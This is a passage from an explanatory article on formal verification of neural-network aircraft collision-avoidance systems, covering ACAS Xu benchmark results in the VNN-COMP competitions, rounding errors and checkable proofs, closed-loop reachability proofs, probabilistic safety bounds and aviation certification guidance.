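*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), which Julian co-wrote, adapts four kinds of verifier, including Reluplex, to find the largest or smallest value that a network can produce. A yes-or-no solver can approach that value through repeated queries. If some input gives an output above 1,000 but none gives one above 2,000, the next query can test 1,500. Optimization would have suited property 1, where the group had to choose the limit of 1,500 in advance, because the maximum would have shown how close each network came to that limit.

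### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Other researchers now use the ten properties to compare their tools. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. In the 2025 competition, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). ACAS Xu was a benchmark that year and again in 2026, when thirteen tools took part.

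The benchmark's 186 instances cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per instance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, included as a baseline, solved 92.

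The best current tools work differently from Reluplex. They start with the whole input range and calculate upper and lower limits for the nodes' values, layer by layer. If the limits on the outputs are tight enough, the property holds. If they are too loose, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again, handling many parts at once on a graphics processor.

Ladner and colleagues identify the instances only by number, but the outcomes fit the order of the 2017 list. For example, the only violations of properties 3 and 4 occur on the three networks that the 2017 tests left out for those properties. The last six instances therefore almost certainly correspond to properties 5 to 10.

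| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | 50.1 hours | 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | Timeout | 1.5 seconds, violated |
| 8 | 11.1 hours, violated | 1.3 seconds, violated |
| 9 | 27.7 hours | 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 seconds |

Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware. The result for property 7 is the most important, because the 2017 run timed out and missed a real violation. The network can advise a strong turn when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds and there has been no earlier alert. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find an input where this happens.

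The 2026 results also cast doubt on the explanation that networks violate property 2 because they are biased towards repeating the previous advisory. In 2017 the group did not test this property on the nine networks whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict". Five of those nine also violate it, and the bias cannot be the reason because it would make them favour "clear of conflict".

Three tools have perfect scores on the original benchmark, so it no longer separates the best tools. The 2026 competition added two sets of 50 ACAS Xu instances, in a format that can express properties of several networks at once. α,β-CROWN solved all 100, but Vibecheck solved 38 of the 50 in one set.

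### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex is not guaranteed to be sound, because rounding errors could lead it to report a property as proved when it is false. SMT solvers normally avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but this is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating point because a large network can require millions of pivots. To make a wrong answer less likely, it puts its current values back into the original equations after every 5,000 pivots, and if the total error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its equations from the originals. Most of the tests needed two rebuilds or fewer.

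Rounding is a smaller problem for counterexamples, because anyone can check one by running the input through the network, as the competition does with every counterexample. A false proof is harder to notice, since it is exposed only if somebody finds a valid counterexample. The 2026 results differ from those of 2017 on one of the 36 networks that the group tested for property 2. They show 34 violations instead of 35, and at least five tools proved the property on each of the other two networks. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from rounding or from small differences between the files.

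A solver can remove much of this doubt by producing a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In the two-node example with inputs up to 0.4, the proof could consist of the statements $y = f_1$, $f_1 = x$, $x \le 0.4$ and $y \ge 0.5$, which together imply the contradiction that 0.5 is at most 0.4. For a larger network, the proof would contain a contradiction like this for every case the solver had split off. The check would be valid even if the search that found these contradictions had errors. Barrett, Guy Katz and others wrote a 2022 paper on producing such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name the proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

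They would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck came second overall in 2026 and had no answers marked incorrect in the main track, but the competition can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

Even a checked proof usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while the software on an aircraft rounds its results. Near the boundary between two advisories, rounding could make the software give a different advisory from the network in the proof. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

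## Proofs that aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter

A network can pass every test of its individual outputs and still steer two aircraft into a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer described the properties researchers had proved with Reluplex as sanity checks, because an encounter is a long series of advisories and each one changes the next input. For example, a left turn and a right turn a second later can each be reasonable, but an aircraft that keeps alternating between them flies more or less straight ahead. A proof that the encounter ends safely has to cover the closed loop, which is the network and the moving aircraft together.

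Most of Julian's proofs of this kind concern HorizontalCAS and its companion VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early version of ACAS Xa. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and its $\tau$ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. No aircraft uses either system, so the proofs demonstrate the method but do not certify a real product.

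### Advisories that leave a way out

Julian, Sharma, Jeannin and colleagues first tried to build the aircraft's motion into the properties being verified. They called an advisory "safeable" if the ownship could follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder afterwards with the strongest available climb or descent. If the encounter begins in a state with a safeable advisory, and the system always gives one when one exists, no NMAC can occur. Reluplex can then search for individual outputs that break this rule.

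It found violations in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, or 9.4%. Two-thirds of them involved "clear of conflict" advisories, and some were real faults, where the network gave no alert just before a collision. Many others lay on the boundary between climbing and descending. The region where a climb is unsafe can touch the region where a descent is unsafe at a single point, and the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues judged this requirement too strict for any network. The test also covers states that the aircraft might never enter if they followed the network's advice.

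### Following every encounter forward

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, avoided that problem by working out which states the aircraft can get into. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the states into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell $c$, find the set $\mathcal{A}_c$ of all advisories that the network could give anywhere in it.
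3. Collect all the cells in which an encounter could begin. This is the first reachable set, $\mathcal{R}_0$.
4. For each cell in the set and each of its possible advisories, calculate the region $R_{c,a}$ where the aircraft could be one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region joins the next set.
5. Repeat until the set contains an NMAC cell or stops changing.

In symbols, the fourth step is

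$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \bigcup_{c \in \mathcal{R}_t} \bigcup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \{c' : c' \cap R_{c,a} \neq \emptyset\}$$

If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC cell, all later sets will be the same, so the proof holds for as long as the encounter lasts.

The second step takes most of the computing time. Julian and Kochenderfer first used Reluplex for it, then switched to ReluVal. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) had reported that ReluVal was 200 times faster on average. ReluVal works with ranges of values, as the best current tools do, but expresses them as formulas instead of plain numbers where it can.

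Wang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs $x$ from 4 to 6 and $y$ from 1 to 5. One hidden node computes $2x + 3y$, another computes $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. With plain numbers, the nodes range from 11 to 27 and from 5 to 11, so the output seems to range from 0 to 22. But an output of 22 is impossible because it requires $x$ and $y$ to be at their highest for one node and at their lowest for the other. ReluVal subtracts the formulas to get $x + 2y$ and finds the true range, 6 to 16. When a ReLU could be either on or off, ReluVal may have to go back to plain numbers.

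The movement of a cell in VerticalCAS takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the intruder is flying level 100 to 110 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 5 ft/s. The network advises a descent, and the pilot responds with an acceleration of −12.2 ft/s². If $h$ is the intruder's relative altitude, $v$ the ownship's climb rate and $a$ its acceleration, the relative altitude one second later is

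$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

The lowest possible value is 100 − 5 + 6.1 = 101.1 ft, and the highest is 110 − 0 + 6.1 = 116.1 ft. The ownship is now descending at 7.2 to 12.2 ft/s.

If each cell covers 10 ft of altitude and 5 ft/s of climb rate, this region overlaps four cells, which together run from 100 to 120 ft and from −15 to −5 ft/s. The method treats every state in these cells as reachable, although the aircraft could be in only a quarter of that area. This over-approximation can cause false alarms, but it contains every state the aircraft could actually reach, so the aircraft are safe if it never includes an NMAC.

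### Results for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, the smallest near the ownship's altitude. ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours. Reluplex had taken 175 CPU-hours to answer 32.8 million queries about an earlier version. The analysis began 40 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation and assumed that the intruder flew level. When they lost horizontal separation, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later and still contained no NMAC.

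This first proof assumed an exact acceleration for each manoeuvre. Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the limits until the proof failed. With a tolerance of 5 ft/s² in either direction, the minimum separation was 101 ft, one foot outside the NMAC zone. At 6 ft/s² it was 12 ft, and they could no longer prove safety. The 5 ft/s² tolerance covers the full range of pilot responses that the designers had assumed for every advisory except "clear of conflict".

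HorizontalCAS was harder to verify because a turn changes the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading at once. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, since distances and angles gave much looser bounds. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 CPU-hours. It proved that an ownship flying at 200 ft/s would stay at least 1,046 ft from an intruder flying straight at 185 ft/s. The method checks positions only once a second, but this margin is large enough to cover the time between checks because the aircraft can close by at most 385 ft in a second.

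The proof failed when the turn rates varied even slightly. To make the system more robust, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in the score table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often but remained provably safe when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second. That tolerance is still small compared with the intruder turn rates of up to 1 degree per second that the table's designers had allowed for.

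Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how late an intruder could appear. They could prove safety for intruders that started outside a circle reaching 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, but not when the circle reached only 10,000 ft ahead. Advisories for more distant intruders are therefore not critical to safety, and a future analysis could save time by using larger cells at those distances.

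### Late pilots, faulty sensors and fast intruders

VerticalCAS failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. If the intruder is just above the ownship and the system advises a descent, a pilot still following an older advisory might climb above the intruder. The system then reverses its advice to a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. This can repeat until there is an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost that prevented a second reversal, reran the analysis and found no reachable NMAC.

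Julian and Kochenderfer modelled sensor error in HorizontalCAS by enlarging each cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. Many of the larger cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn whatever the previous advisory was, so the reachable set included aircraft that repeatedly reversed direction. They suggested heavier penalties for reversals or a limit on their number, but did not report testing either.

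They had no fix for encounters in which the intruder is as fast as the ownship. In their first trials, approximation errors let the intruder get closer at each step until it reached the ownship. An intruder at least as fast and agile as the ownship may actually be able to chase it down, and no advisory can rule that out. This is a serious limitation for unmanned aircraft, which often share airspace with faster traffic.

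### When a proof fails

A failed proof does not show that a system is unsafe, because the path to the NMAC may run through states that exist only in the over-approximation. Julian and Kochenderfer measured this effect on a standard test problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain speed. They proved that the car would always reach the top with disturbances of up to 0.25 in its control input. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car, the car reached the top at any level below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the car therefore seems to succeed, but the method cannot prove it. Random disturbances made no difference at any level, so ordinary simulation would have missed the failures above 0.5.

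Using smaller cells can turn an inconclusive analysis into a proof. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied networks trained on an early prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. Their analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the same networks kept the aircraft at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally. The proof covers encounters in which speeds are constant, the ownship is the faster aircraft, and the intruder flies straight.

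Irfan and colleagues also analysed the original table, so their study is an unusually direct test of whether compression reduces safety. They considered intruders that could first appear far away either horizontally or vertically, and then only those already at the ownship's altitude.

| Turn-rate tolerance (°/s) | Table, any direction (ft) | Networks, any direction (ft) | Table, same altitude (ft) | Networks, same altitude (ft) |
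|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 541 | 993 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 460 | 820 |

The figures are the smallest separations the analysis could guarantee, so any figure below 500 ft means the analysis did not prove safety. The analysis proved the networks safe in every case where it proved the table safe, and in some other cases. This is good evidence that compression did no harm here, but weaker evidence that the networks are safer than the table, because the real separations could exceed the guaranteed ones by different amounts for the networks and the table.

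The same study shows why small irregularities in a network need not be dangerous. Irfan and colleagues used Marabou to check whether the networks gave a single advisory throughout regions where the table does. In a sample of these regions, the typical network gave the expected advisory in 99.7% of the volume, but one network gave it in only 67%. The closed-loop proof still held, because later advisories can make up for a poor one.

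### Probabilities instead of worst cases

A reachability proof treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of bad responses the same as a likely one. As the assumptions about pilots and intruders become more realistic, there is nearly always some combination of movements that leads to a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, which Julian co-wrote, therefore sets an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

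The calculation gives every NMAC cell a probability of 1 and works backwards. For any other cell $c$, it uses

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_i} P(c')$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the aircraft move in the $i$-th way, and $\mathcal{C}'_i$ is the set of cells where they could then end up. The formula uses the worst of these cells for each movement and the worst advisory that the network might give. For example, suppose the aircraft could move in two ways under one advisory. If the first movement has probability 0.7 and its worst cell has NMAC probability 0.02, and the second has probability 0.3 and its worst cell has NMAC probability 0.1, the result for that advisory is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.044.

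The team applied this to VerticalCAS with a pessimistic model of the pilot, who responds one second late and, after most advisories, has a 20% chance each second of accelerating the wrong way. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder climb rate, a coarse grid gave a useless limit of 1. Splitting the cells where the probabilities varied most lowered it to 0.0268. Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a limit of 0.0605.

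This limit, about one NMAC in 17 encounters, is for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and is not an average across encounters. The team expected more computing to lower it. For two aircraft in level flight, the limit was 0.0473, close to the rates the team estimated from simulations and from the score table. The guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities, so a different model of pilot behaviour would need a new calculation.

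### Independent tests of the ACAS Xu networks

Other researchers have run closed-loop tests on the 45 networks from the Reluplex study, which were derived from an early prototype of ACAS Xu itself. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which should have made collisions easier to avoid.

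Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on every one. They then worked backwards from every possible NMAC, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeping the states in which the network would have given the advisory leading there. If a chain of such states went back beyond 60,760 ft, where the system starts to operate, the rounded system was unsafe. They then made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system without rounding.

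These collisions are actual counterexamples under the model, unlike the failed proofs for HorizontalCAS. Compression may not have caused them, because the original table might have led to the same collisions. The tests covered ownships as slow as 100 ft/s and intruders as fast as 1,200 ft/s. Speed seems to matter, because Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when they restricted the ownship's speed.

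*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson, Bak and colleagues, proved the ownship safe in all ten scenarios tested. This is compatible with the earlier result because the ten scenarios cover only a small part of the possible encounters. In each, the speeds were fixed, both aircraft were at the same altitude, the intruder flew straight, and the ownship could start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 ft. The scenarios used only five of the 45 networks.

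Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two tools that represent reachable sets more tightly than ReluVal does. They report that an earlier study by Clavière and colleagues, which used ReluVal, could verify only 75% of the area when the intruder approached from the side. The newer tools verified all of it, so the other 25% had gone unverified because of a weakness in the earlier method. One tool took about three minutes per scenario and the other 39 hours.

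*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, combines the faster of these tools with Verse, a program that calculates how the aircraft move. The method can handle sensor noise, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, which is weaker than a strict proof, because Verse uses simulations to estimate how strongly small changes affect a flight path.

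### Safety nets and the regulators

In the newest work on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues ran the networks on every state in the original tables and stored the correct advisory in a small table wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system would check this small table first and use the network only if it found no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. With the corrections included, the system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS.

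This guarantees the table's advisory at every grid point, but not between grid points, where aircraft nearly always are. It also reproduces any mistakes in the table. A closed-loop proof complements it by covering the states between grid points, and can also reveal weaknesses in the table.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, also describe initial guidance on certifying AI from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA. EASA's concept paper asks developers for measurable limits on how far a network's performance may differ on new data, tests against a formal specification, and evidence that the network is stable and robust in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. Statistical testing alone is not enough to meet these objectives, but as Christensen and colleagues summarize them, none specifically requires a proof about whole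 encounters. Christensen and colleagues describe their own guarantee as an EASA requirement in one place and as going beyond what EASA requires in another.

Existing certification methods have worked for a few machine-learning systems, including one that recognizes runway signs. These systems were at or below design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. More critical systems need new methods specific to AI. Collision avoidance would probably be one of these more critical systems, since a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.
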